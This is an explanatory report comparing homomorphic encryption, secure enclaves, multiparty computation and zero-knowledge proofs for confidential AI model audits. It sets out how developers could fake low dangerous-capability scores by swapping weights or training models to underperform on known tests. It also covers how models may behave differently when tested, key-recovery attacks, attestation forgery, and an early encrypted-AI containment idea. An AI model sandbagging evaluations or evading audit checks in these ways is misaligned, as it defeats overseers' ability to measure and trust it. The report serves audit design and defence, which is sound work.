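# Homomorphic encryption for AI audits: its limits beside secure enclaves, multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs

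## What an AI audit must hide and what it must prove

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. Its simplest use is to run a calculation on someone else's server without trusting that server with the data. Researchers have also proposed it for auditing AI models, where two organisations each hold something they do not want the other to see. Secure enclaves, multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs are alternatives for this purpose, and can also be combined with it. An AI audit here means roughly what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes: an outside body checks a company's claims about safety and security, using information that the company does not publish. Much of that work is reading documents and interviewing staff. Cryptography is relevant mainly to another part, running tests on a model.

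One such test might use a few hundred questions, written by a government institute (the evaluator), to measure whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The company that owns the model (the developer) keeps its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, on its own servers. Both sides want a single figure, the share of questions on which the model gave dangerous help, but the evaluator does not want to hand over its questions, nor the developer its weights.

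The evaluator worries that the model will be trained on its test questions, which arrive in plain text if sent through the developer's ordinary online interface. Contracts and promises to keep no logs have long protected tests of this kind, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that questions can still enter later training data by accident. It cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined, and a 2026 study in which such leaks inflated scores, more so for larger models. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer has a reason to want a low score instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer who knows the questions could train the model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them.

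Developers worry that their model weights will be stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" because they embody everything the company spent on data, computing and research. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and some computing power to run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Weights can leak without a break-in, as they did after Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, weights included, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists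 the case as an accidental exposure.

Companies already share secrets with outsiders. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers all see sensitive material under controlled terms, and contracts will probably remain part of any AI audit. But a contract only punishes a leak after someone has noticed it, and neither weights on a public network nor questions a model has learned can be taken back. The problem is also becoming practical. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post in December 2026, reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so the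 depth of access will depend a good deal on what the companies feel safe granting.

### Six questions about a score

Suppose that after the test, the evaluator announces that the model gave dangerous help on 4% of the questions. Anyone who wants to rely on that figure, or to design a system that produces such figures, needs to know the following.

1. Can the developer see the tests?
2. Can the evaluator see the weights?
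3. Did the agreed computation run, and did its result arrive unaltered?
4. Did it run on the agreed model, and do users get that same model?
5. What did the developer train the model on?
6. Does the result say how the model will behave once people use it?

An audit must keep the tests and the weights confidential, which means that neither party learns anything about the other's secret beyond the agreed output. The two sides have to choose that output carefully, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct at least part of a model's weights from its answers alone. A single percentage reveals much less than a transcript of every answer.

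Integrity is the guarantee that the agreed computation ran on the agreed inputs and that nobody altered the result. Trask and colleagues use the word "veracity" for much the same thing. They describe a failure in which the computer's operator pretends to run the program the customer asked for, but runs a different one and sends back false results.

Even a correct computation can mislead if it runs on the wrong model, so an audit must also prove model identity, meaning that the audited model is the agreed one and the one users later get. Otherwise, the developer could submit a cautious version for the audit and sell a less cautious one. Even an honest developer can break this link, because companies constantly adjust their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can also mislead by choosing which results to publish.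 Trask and colleagues describe a leading company that tried 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and then published the top scorer. Every trial may have run correctly, but the published score still flatters the company because readers do not know how many other versions it tried.

Training matters because a score alone doesn't show whether the test questions were in the model's training data. Evaluators can seldom check this. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, do not receive information about how companies train leading models.

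The AI Security Institute describes an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable, so the result may not predict how the system behaves after the test. According to The Star, the institute also studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and act differently as a result. If they do, a low score on dangerous questions could mean only that the model is more cautious during tests. This problem would remain even if the developer and the evaluator trusted each other completely.

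### Privacy and verification

In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) use five terms that separate most of these concerns. They treat an audit as a flow of information and ask who should be able to learn what. Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. Output privacy means that the recipient of a result cannot work backwards from it to the inputs. Input verification lets a recipient check where the inputs came from, for example which version of a model the developer used. Output verification lets the recipient check the processing itself, for example that the developer did not change the evaluator's code. Flow governance concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement. In the example audit, it would settle whether the developer alone could cancel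 a run, or the evaluator alone could order another.

A letter illustrates the five properties. The envelope keeps strangers from reading it (input privacy), and the writer leaves out personal details that the reader should not have (output privacy). The signature shows who wrote it (input verification), and an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody tampered with it on the way (output verification). Keeping the letter in a safe with a combination lock ensures that only the intended recipient can open it (flow governance).

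Privacy on its own can get in the way of checking, because a recipient who cannot see the inputs loses the usual means of telling whether they are genuine. The paper therefore warns that "privacy must be balanced with verification", and gives the example of a driving licence. A barman needs to know only that a customer is old enough to drink, but a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. He has to look at the whole card, and so learns more than he needs.

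The traditional solution is a trusted intermediary. The evaluator and the developer could both give their secrets to a neutral laboratory, which would run the test and report the score. But the laboratory would then know more than either party did, and somebody would have to oversee it. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Enclaves and cryptographic protocols are attempts to provide the same service without trusting an intermediary, or at least while trusting a more limited one.

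### Assumptions about cheating

How much verification an audit needs depends on how badly the parties might behave. Cryptographers work with two standard assumptions. An honest-but-curious party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it sees. An honest-but-curious developer, for example, would run the right model on every question but keep a copy of the questions. A malicious party may depart from the procedure in any way that serves it, for example by running a weaker model or inventing the answers.

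*Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards* (Martindale, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes an assumption in between, called covert security. A party may cheat in any way but has reason to fear being caught, so a high chance of detection is enough to deter it. This arguably fits a large company with a reputation to lose. Brundage and colleagues set a stricter standard for the highest of their four audit levels, at which the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

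Many defences against cheating use a commitment, which is a published fingerprint of secret data that fixes the data without revealing it. It works like an election forecast left with a friend in a sealed envelope before the vote. The friend cannot read the forecast, and the forecaster can no longer change it. To commit to a model, the developer feeds its weights and a random number into a mathematical function and publishes the short string that the function returns. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the developer cannot find different weights that would produce it. The developer cannot secretly switch models after the questions arrive if it has already published the string, provided that something else ties the test run to that string.

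### Four tools

Homomorphic encryption (HE) makes it possible to compute on encrypted numbers and get the encrypted form of the right answer. Martindale and colleagues, writing for inspectors of nuclear plants whose operators have secrets to protect, give a small example in which 2 and 3 are encrypted, the encrypted versions are added, and the sum decrypts to 5. A server that receives Enc(x), the encrypted form of x, can produce Enc(f(x)) without learning x. If this works for any function f, the encryption is fully homomorphic (FHE). In the example audit, the evaluator would create a public key, which encrypts, and a private key, which decrypts and which it would keep. It would send encrypted questions to the developer, who would run the model on them without handing over the weights and return encrypted answers that only the evaluator could decrypt. Because the developer could not read the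 questions, the evaluator would not have to trust it to keep them secret. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to run the agreed computation on the agreed model. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that protection against a malicious party requires a further tool, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a chip that is isolated from the machine's owner. The chip encrypts whatever leaves the processor for memory, so even an administrator with full control of the machine sees only scrambled data. Inside the processor, the computation runs on unencrypted numbers. For the audit, the developer would send in the weights and the evaluator would send in the questions, each over an encrypted connection, and the enclave would release only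 the score. Before sending anything, both would check an attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies the software inside. The enclave's security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip, so both parties have to trust the manufacturer as well as the software they agreed to run. Trask and colleagues add that both parties must also trust the manufacturer and the company operating the machine not to collude against them.

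Multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without disclosing their fortunes. One common technique is to split every number into random shares. For example, three servers could use only the digits 0 to 9 and keep only the last digit of any sum. The number 7 could then be split into 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17 and so give 7. Two servers that pool their shares still learn nothing about the number, because the third share could be any digit. If a second number, 5, is split into 1, 6 and 8, each server adds its own two shares, giving 5, 5 and 2. These add up to 12 and so give 2, the last digit of 7 plus 5. Multiplication works on the same principle but requires the servers to exchange messages. In the audit, the developer would split the weights into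 shares, the evaluator would split the questions, and only the evaluator would combine the shares of the result. The weights and questions could be exposed if too many servers pooled their shares. Some protocols require each party to trust only itself, while others assume that most of the servers are honest.

With a zero-knowledge proof (ZKP), one party convinces another that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The barman would learn that his customer is over 18 without seeing a name, address or date of birth. Martindale and colleagues list three properties that such a proof must have: an honest checker accepts a true statement, a cheat has only a tolerably small chance of getting a false one accepted, and the checker learns only whether the statement is true. In the audit, the developer would prove a statement such as "the model behind this commitment,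 given these questions, produced these answers". The weights stay with the developer, and the evaluator relies on the proof instead of the developer's word. In this simple form, the developer sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them to prove anything about the answers. ZkAudit, an audit system built on such proofs, has the developer commit to its training data as well as its weights.

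## An audit under homomorphic encryption

One early proposal to use homomorphic encryption for AI safety, unrelated to audits, came from a March 2017 blog post by Andrew Trask (iamtrask, 2017). He offered it as a possible technical answer to the fear that a very powerful AI might one day choose to harm humanity. He showed how to train a small neural network on unencrypted data while keeping its weights encrypted. A thief could do nothing useful with a copy of the network, and its predictions would also be encrypted. Only the person with the secret key could read them, and that person could decrypt a single prediction or release the whole AI.

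Critics replied that encryption does nothing about the AI's aims. A powerful system with encrypted weights can still pursue something other than what its makers wanted. Its outputs are harmless but useless until the key-holder decrypts them, and a decrypted answer might persuade the key-holder to release the system or have effects they did not foresee. A later post, *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, adds that such schemes rest on the computational assumption that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved quickly, and a superintelligence might solve them.

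These objections seem right insofar as the proposal was meant to control an AI. Some readers defended it more narrowly, as protection against people who might steal an AI or tamper with it. An audit needs similar protection, because the developer and the evaluator each want to keep a secret from another organisation.

### Encrypted tests or encrypted weights

The evaluator can encrypt its tests and have the developer run the model on them, or the developer can encrypt its weights and let the evaluator run the encrypted model on its own machines. Whoever encrypts also keeps the secret key, so only that party can read the result.

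Encrypting the tests doesn't stop the developer from running any model it likes. The evaluator can also cheat by announcing a false score, since it alone decrypts the answers. The developer, which never saw the questions, would struggle to prove the score wrong. Unless the scoring is also done under encryption, the evaluator receives every answer as well as the final score. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) add in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that an encrypted result can contain faint traces of the computation that produced it. The developer can hide these by adding extra random noise before returning the result.

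With encrypted weights, the evaluator controls the computation, but the developer can supply the wrong weights. The developer can also decrypt a score of 4% and report 2%, unless it has to attach a zero-knowledge proof that it decrypted correctly. The evaluator can cheat by returning one of the encrypted weights in place of a score, so that the developer unknowingly decrypts and discloses it. A developer that decrypts only one number per audit would reveal very little this way, but one that decrypts thousands of answers could reveal much more. Decrypting the answers would also let the developer learn about the tests, since the question can often be inferred from the answer.

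Encrypting the weights probably also makes the computation slower. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one, and a language model multiplies by its weights at every layer. Most research on running language models under encryption keeps the weights in plain text, because it addresses the case of a customer who wants to hide a prompt from a cloud company. An evaluator with secret tests is in much the same position.

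### A wrong answer that decrypts correctly

A very small model shows what is missing. Suppose that the agreed model is

f(x) = w1·x + w2, with w1 = (2, −1) and w2 = 4,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The test x = (3, 5) should give 2×3 − 1×5 + 4 = 5. Suppose also that any result above 4 counts as dangerous help.

A simplified encryption scheme is enough to run this model. The evaluator's secret key is the number 7. To encrypt a number m, the evaluator picks a random number a, computes b = 7a + m, and sends the pair (a, b). To decrypt, it computes b − 7a. If the evaluator picks 20 for the first entry of the test and 11 for the second, the developer receives (20, 143) and (11, 82). The developer doubles the first pair, subtracts the second, adds 4 to the right-hand number, and returns the result, (29, 208). The evaluator computes 208 − 7×29 and gets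 5, the right answer, although the developer never knew the key or the test. Real schemes use keys with thousands of entries and add a little random error, called noise, to every encryption. Without the noise, an attacker could work out the key.

Suppose that the developer uses w1 = (0, 0) and w2 = 1 instead. The result is then 1 for every test. The developer might return (30, 211), a fresh encryption of 1 that it can make with the evaluator's public key. The evaluator decrypts this by computing 211 − 7×30 = 1 and finds nothing wrong, because (30, 211) is a valid encryption of a valid number and contains no record of which weights the developer used.

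An evaluator would eventually become suspicious of a model that gave the same answer to every question. But a more careful developer could keep w1 as agreed and lower w2 from 4 to 3. The results would then vary from test to test as they should, but each would be lower by 1. The test above would give 4 and no longer count as dangerous.

Other kinds of encryption guard against tampering by attaching a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the message. Such a code would defeat the purpose here, because homomorphic encryption works only if anyone can alter the encrypted data without the key. The developer did this when it turned (20, 143) and (11, 82) into (29, 208). It could compute a wrong function in the same way.

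### How a cheating developer can learn the key

The cheating developer has falsified a result without learning anything about the tests. Under some conditions it can also learn the secret key, and then read everything. Suppose it suspects that the key is either 6 or 7. It takes the correct result (29, 208), adds 1,000 to the left-hand number, and adds 1,000 times its guess to the right-hand number. If it guesses 7, the pair becomes (1,029, 7,208), which still decrypts to 5. If it guesses 6, the pair becomes (1,029, 6,208), which decrypts to −995. An evaluator expecting a small number will notice the error and ask for another run, and the developer learns from that request that its guess was wrong.

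Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, built a practical version against CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic that is popular for running neural networks. Their attack tests the key's entries separately or in groups, because guessing thousands of entries at once would be infeasible. It recovered the full key in every case they tried. A typical key with 65,536 entries took about 109,000 accept-or-reject reactions, and a key of the same length with only 128 nonzero entries took about 1,800. The attack needs only some public keys that CKKS systems commonly hand out and a client whose reactions the server can see. It does not break the mathematics of the encryption.

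An audit with a few hundred questions would give the developer far fewer reactions than that, especially if the evaluator revealed nothing before the final score. The danger is greater for a permanent testing service that automatically repeats failed runs under the same key. In either case, the tests are protected from the developer only if the developer follows the protocol or the evaluator is careful about how it responds.

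### Proving that the right model ran

Viand and colleagues show that attaching a zero-knowledge proof that the agreed computation was carried out is not enough when the party doing the computing has secret inputs of its own, as the developer does. The proof shows that the result is f(x, w) for *some* weights w. In the example, the developer can prove that 1 is the output of f, because f outputs 1 when w1 = (0, 0) and w2 = 1. By setting w1 to zero and w2 to any number, it can prove any result. A real language model is harder to manipulate than this formula, but the developer could still run a more cautious version of the model and produce a valid proof.

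Checking the model beforehand doesn't solve the problem either. Viand and colleagues point out that after a customer has tested a model on questions with known answers and been satisfied with its accuracy, the company could switch to a worse one without the customer noticing. They propose that the company publish a commitment to its weights before the trial, and that each later proof show that the weights used match the commitment. A developer that has committed to (2, −1) and 4 can then prove only the result 5 for the test (3, 5). The proof should also show that the weights lie within an agreed range, since oversized numbers can make the noise overwhelm the result and cause the kind of reaction that exposes the key.

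This would provide integrity and part of model identity, because the evaluator would know that the committed model had produced the audit's answers, but not that users get the same model. To show that, the developer would have to attach similar proofs to its answers to users, or link the commitment to its public service in some other way.

Proving an encrypted computation takes far longer than running it. One of the programs that Viand and colleagues timed has the same form as the small model above, an encrypted input multiplied by one secret number and added to another. The encrypted computation took 0.011 seconds. The fastest of four proof systems then took 305 seconds to prove it, roughly 28,000 times as long. Another took 473 seconds after a one-time setup of about eight minutes, though the client could check its proofs in 0.002 seconds. The remaining two took more than an hour each.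 Running the encrypted computation inside a secure enclave, which attests to the program in place of a proof, took 1.1 seconds. The paper concludes that proofs were already practical for some high-value uses, but that was for programs with a handful of operations.

Researchers have looked for checks that need less computation. One scheme from 2024 mixes the real input, m, with two inputs, v1 and v2, whose correct results the client already knows. The client encrypts the list (v1, m, m, v2) in an order that only it knows, and accepts the answer if both known results are right and the two copies of m agree. Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, showed how a server can defeat this check. The server compares the entries under encryption and obtains an encrypted list, (0, 1, 1, 0), that marks the repeated ones. It then uses this list to replace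 only the marked results with false ones, without learning where they are. The attack always succeeds when the encryption is fully homomorphic. A different attack always succeeds against a second encoding from the same 2024 work, and an attack on a third scheme, designed by other researchers, succeeds with a probability of 70.2% at that scheme's recommended settings.

Trick questions are poorly suited to an audit because the evaluator would need to know in advance exactly what the model should output, and it cannot calculate that without the weights.

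Full proofs have become faster since 2023. In *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) designed proofs for CKKS and tested them on three small neural networks. The middle one has about 3,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. The main part of its proof took 2 minutes 47 seconds on a single processor thread and covered 4,096 inputs at once. For the largest network, this part took just under six minutes, while the previous method would by their estimate take at least 80 minutes on up to 48 threads. They estimated some of the other costs instead of measuring them, and they have not yet built the complete checking procedure. More importantly for audits, they leave secret models to future work, although they expect standard techniques to handle them. Proving an encrypted run of a language model with billions of weights is still a long way off.

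### The cost of one question

Without proofs, homomorphic encryption can now run a small language model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, a system released in September 2026. It runs Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on an encrypted input of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centres. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported times of 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, for the same model and number of encrypted tokens.

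These times cover one pass over the prompt, which predicts only the next token. At TurboFHE's speed, 300 multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers would take just under eight hours on one chip, or a little over two hours on eight, which is practical for an audit. Written answers would take longer because the model has to run again for every token it adds. Many tests of dangerous capabilities ask for long explanations or have the model work through a task in many steps, and 128 tokens is only about a hundred words. Neither paper times the same pass without encryption, but ordinary chatbots, which often run much larger models, usually start answering within seconds.

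Themis also assumes an honest-but-curious server and public model weights, assumptions that would not hold in many audits. The client uses a table from the model to convert each token into a list of numbers before encrypting it. An evaluator using Themis as it stands would therefore need part of the model that the developer wants to protect.

Even an honest developer would be testing a slightly different model from the one it sells. CKKS can add and multiply, but it cannot directly compute some other functions inside a language model, so Themis replaces them with polynomials that give nearly the same values. In an unencrypted trial, this raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, only from 12.67 to 12.79. The paper still has a placeholder for the encrypted model's score, though three encrypted runs on one prompt all gave the expected next token. The polynomials are accurate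 only within a range that Fan and colleagues set from samples of ordinary text, plus a safety margin. Questions about pathogens or computer exploits may push the polynomials' inputs outside that range more often, so an evaluator would want to check this before trusting a low score on them.

### Where encryption is enough

The case for homomorphic encryption is good when the only worry is that the tests will leak. Suppose a developer and an evaluator both want an honest measure of a model's mathematical ability, and the only danger is that the questions slip into training data by accident. Encrypting the questions prevents this, whatever the developer's staff do with the files they receive. Viand and colleagues accept that assuming an honest-but-curious server may be reasonable between trusted institutions, or where the aim is to comply with a privacy rule. But they warn that an outsider can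 break into an honest company's servers and cheat in its place.

Homomorphic encryption also requires less trust in third parties than an enclave does. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that researchers anywhere can study, whereas both sides of an enclave audit have to trust the chip's manufacturer. This could matter a great deal if the developer and the evaluator are in rival countries and the manufacturer is in one of them.

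Running times are also falling quickly. Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier design called THOR to Llama-3-8B and found that it needed 1,651.9 seconds, about four and a half times as long as Themis. THOR was designed for BERT-base, a much smaller model, and took about ten minutes per input on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, cut this to 2.36 minutes, averaged over a batch of inputs, and You and colleagues cut it to 24.6 seconds. The hardware and methods differ, so these figures measure progress only roughly, but they all show running times falling. TurboFHE runs Llama-3-8B less than four times as fast on eight H100s as on one, so extra chips help less than one might hope.

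How much an evaluator needs integrity guarantees depends on whether the developer wants a high or low score. A developer wants a high score on a test of mathematical ability, but it cannot fake correct answers to questions it cannot read, so the most it can do is run a better model than the one it sells. It wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and that is much easier to fake because almost any weaker or more cautious model will produce one.

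## Audits inside secure enclaves

A secure enclave makes a low score much harder to fake, because its attestation shows which software ran. Enclaves are also far faster than homomorphic encryption. But both sides have to trust the chip, and since October 2025 researchers have found several ways to forge attestations.

### A trial with stand-in secrets

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave audit with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe it was the first practical test of its kind between two organisations on Nvidia's H100. The H100 was the first GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models, to have an enclave mode. Each organisation kept its secret on its own server, alongside a mock version with the same format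 but invented contents. The enclave ran on a rented machine in Microsoft's cloud.

1. A researcher at either organisation studies the mock model and the mock tests, and writes the evaluation code using them.
2. The researcher submits the code, along with rules about its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it.
3. Both organisations read the code and the rules, check the enclave's attestation and sign their approval.
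4. Each organisation's server sends its secret to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
5. The enclave runs the approved code on the model and the tests.
6. The enclave releases the result only to the people the rules allow, in this case the researcher who started the run. It then shuts down and erases whatever remains.

The attestation in step 3 covers each layer of software on the machine, from the firmware that starts it to the application that runs the evaluation. Each organisation compares the signed values with the ones it expects. In the pilot, services run by Microsoft and Nvidia verified the signatures. Anyone could run such a service, but the parties would have to trust the operator.

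Attestation doesn't replace reading the code. If the evaluation code copied the weights into the result, the enclave would run it as written, and the attestation would correctly confirm that the enclave had run that code.

Instead of real secrets, the trial used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's tests. It therefore gives little evidence about whether an enclave could handle a leading model. It mainly measured how long two organisations take to agree on a computation. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds was spent transferring the files, running the code and returning the result. With real weights and tests, lawyers and security staff would probably be involved and the process would take much longer.

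The outside researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, but a developer may consider its architecture a trade secret. Trask and colleagues were working on a way to hide it. They also warn that when a model runs across many GPUs, the timing of messages between the GPUs could reveal something about the model's design.

### Linking the score to the public model

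The pilot had no step to show that the audited model was the one users get. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses hashes to show this. A hash is a file's short fingerprint, like the one a developer publishes as a commitment.

The audit begins when an enclave loads software whose source code is public, so that anyone can rebuild it and check that the hash matches. The enclave creates a new key pair, and the chip signs an attestation containing the public key and the measurements of the loaded software. After checking the attestation, the developer uses the public key to encrypt its weights and sends them to the enclave. The evaluator does the same with its audit code and test questions. Only this enclave can decrypt them, because the private key never leaves it.

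The enclave runs the audit code on the model and produces a single result, such as 4%. The chip then signs a record of the form

(hash of the model, hash of the audit code, hash of the dataset, 4%)

and the enclave publishes the record in a public log. The hashes prevent anyone from later attaching the 4% to a different model or an easier set of questions.

In this design, the evaluator shows its code to a regulator but not to the developer. The developer therefore depends on the limit of one result per audit to stop the code from leaking the model's weights. In the OpenMined pilot, the developer could read the code.

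To let users check the model, the developer also runs its public service in an enclave. This enclave downloads the record from the log, computes the hash of the model the developer loads, and stops if the hash does not match the record. A developer that submitted the small example model with w2 lowered from 4 to 3 could not then serve the version with w2 at 4 under the same score. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the question, the reply and the audit result, and the user can compare this statement with the log. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good score can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

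This covers both parts of model identity, but only for replies that come from such enclaves, so the developer would have to move its public service into them. The developer would also need a new audit after every update to the weights, because any update changes the hash.

### Speed and cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their audit on Llama-3.1-8B using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which limited them to a CPU. To fit the model into memory, they stored its weights at 4 bits each, compared with 16 in the GPU version. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores, and with a GPU.

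| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that difference comes from doing without a GPU, since the enclave costs only 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for the ordinary processor.

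Enclaves that include a GPU should therefore add much less overhead. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for the H100, a figure from 2024 that their pilot did not test. Schnabl and colleagues expected a full audit system on such GPUs to have an overhead of about five times at best. The first figure covers only the chip, which may explain part of the gap. Either overhead would be small next to that of homomorphic encryption. Even the slow enclave in the table produced a token about every half second, while TurboFHE took a minute and a half per token on one H100.

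The 4-bit model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model's, which raises doubt about whether the two can be treated as the same model. The design lets an enclave make the 4-bit version and sign a record proving that it came from the full model. An evaluator would still have to show that the two behave alike on dangerous questions.

### Attacks on the hardware

If a developer can forge an attestation, it can run any program on any model and attach a valid signature to any score. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that this was possible with less than $1,000 of equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. They needed control of the server's operating system and physical access to attach a device to its memory. They extracted the key used for an Intel machine's attestations while Intel's checks still rated the machine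 as fully trusted, which let them sign reports for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads outside any enclave, and took signing keys from a program inside an AMD enclave. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice.

Neither AMD nor Intel offered a fix. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks were outside the scope of its enclaves and that it planned no countermeasures. Intel also put physical attacks out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in its current chips. Buyers may not realise that physical attacks are out of scope. RAND's *Confidential Computing,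 Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a security guide, repeats one company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper attack, disclosed in September 2026. The parts cost $159, and an attacker who controls the server's software needs only one short visit to install them. On Intel's enclaves, the team obtained a valid attestation that identified a rogue program as a trustworthy one. In Intel's default mode, they could also read another customer's protected memory without leaving a trace. A stricter optional mode prevents the memory from being read, but not the attestation from being forged. The attack also interferes with AMD's enclaves. The team told both manufacturers before publishing, but both had already declared physical attacks of this kind out of scope.

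Mior, an attack on AMD's enclaves, requires no device attached to the server's memory. It became public in November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker must control the firmware that starts the server, the software that manages its virtual machines, and a device such as a graphics card. In laboratory tests on one recent AMD processor, researchers at ETH Zurich used Mior to read and change an enclave's memory, and to make a malicious program's attestation describe a harmless program. Skyfall, published in the same week, can read secrets from an enclave but does not forge attestations.

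AMD lists fixes dated August 12 for both of these attacks, and planned to send server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Unlike TEE.fail, these attacks rely on hostile software on the host, which AMD's enclaves are supposed to withstand. An audit benefits from the fixes only if the host has installed them, so the evaluator should check the firmware version before sending its tests.

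### Attacks on the connection

The connection to the enclave is another weakness, because a client can check the attestation of a genuine enclave and then unknowingly send its secrets to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this kind of diversion. The affected products include the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a poster by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), explains that some protocols replace the usual certificate of a server's identity with evidence about its software, so the client knows what software it has reached but not whose machine is running it.

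The attacker has to control the network and hold the attestation key of any one machine in the world, according to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the organisation that sets internet standards. TEE.fail showed how to get such a key. With it, the attacker could receive weights that a developer believed it was sending to a well-guarded laboratory.

Anjuna, which sells enclave software, accepts the finding but argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke a particular way of building the connection, not the hardware or attestation itself. That seems fair, and repairs are under way. For example, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes checking the key of the live connection and withholding sensitive data until the check succeeds. But an attacker who can forge attestations could probably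 still pass any check that accepts every genuine chip, so the client also needs to know which machine it has reached and who controls it.

### Who hosts the machine

The developer under audit may have physical access to the enclave. Trask and colleagues wrote that either party could host it, because nobody had to trust the host. TEE.fail and DDRop make that claim hard to defend. A developer that hosted the enclave could read the evaluator's questions and sign a score that no test had produced. Homomorphic encryption would normally at least keep the questions hidden. If the evaluator hosts the enclave instead, the developer's weights are at risk.

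Such an attack would be deliberate fraud, probably involving several employees, and the device would be evidence against them, so most companies would have good reason not to try it. Enclaves also still protect against more ordinary dangers, such as a curious administrator or an intruder without access to the building. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, similarly describes the technology as adding a significant layer of defence, despite its vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications. This protection may be enough for a routine audit, but not for one that has to rule out significant deception by the developer.

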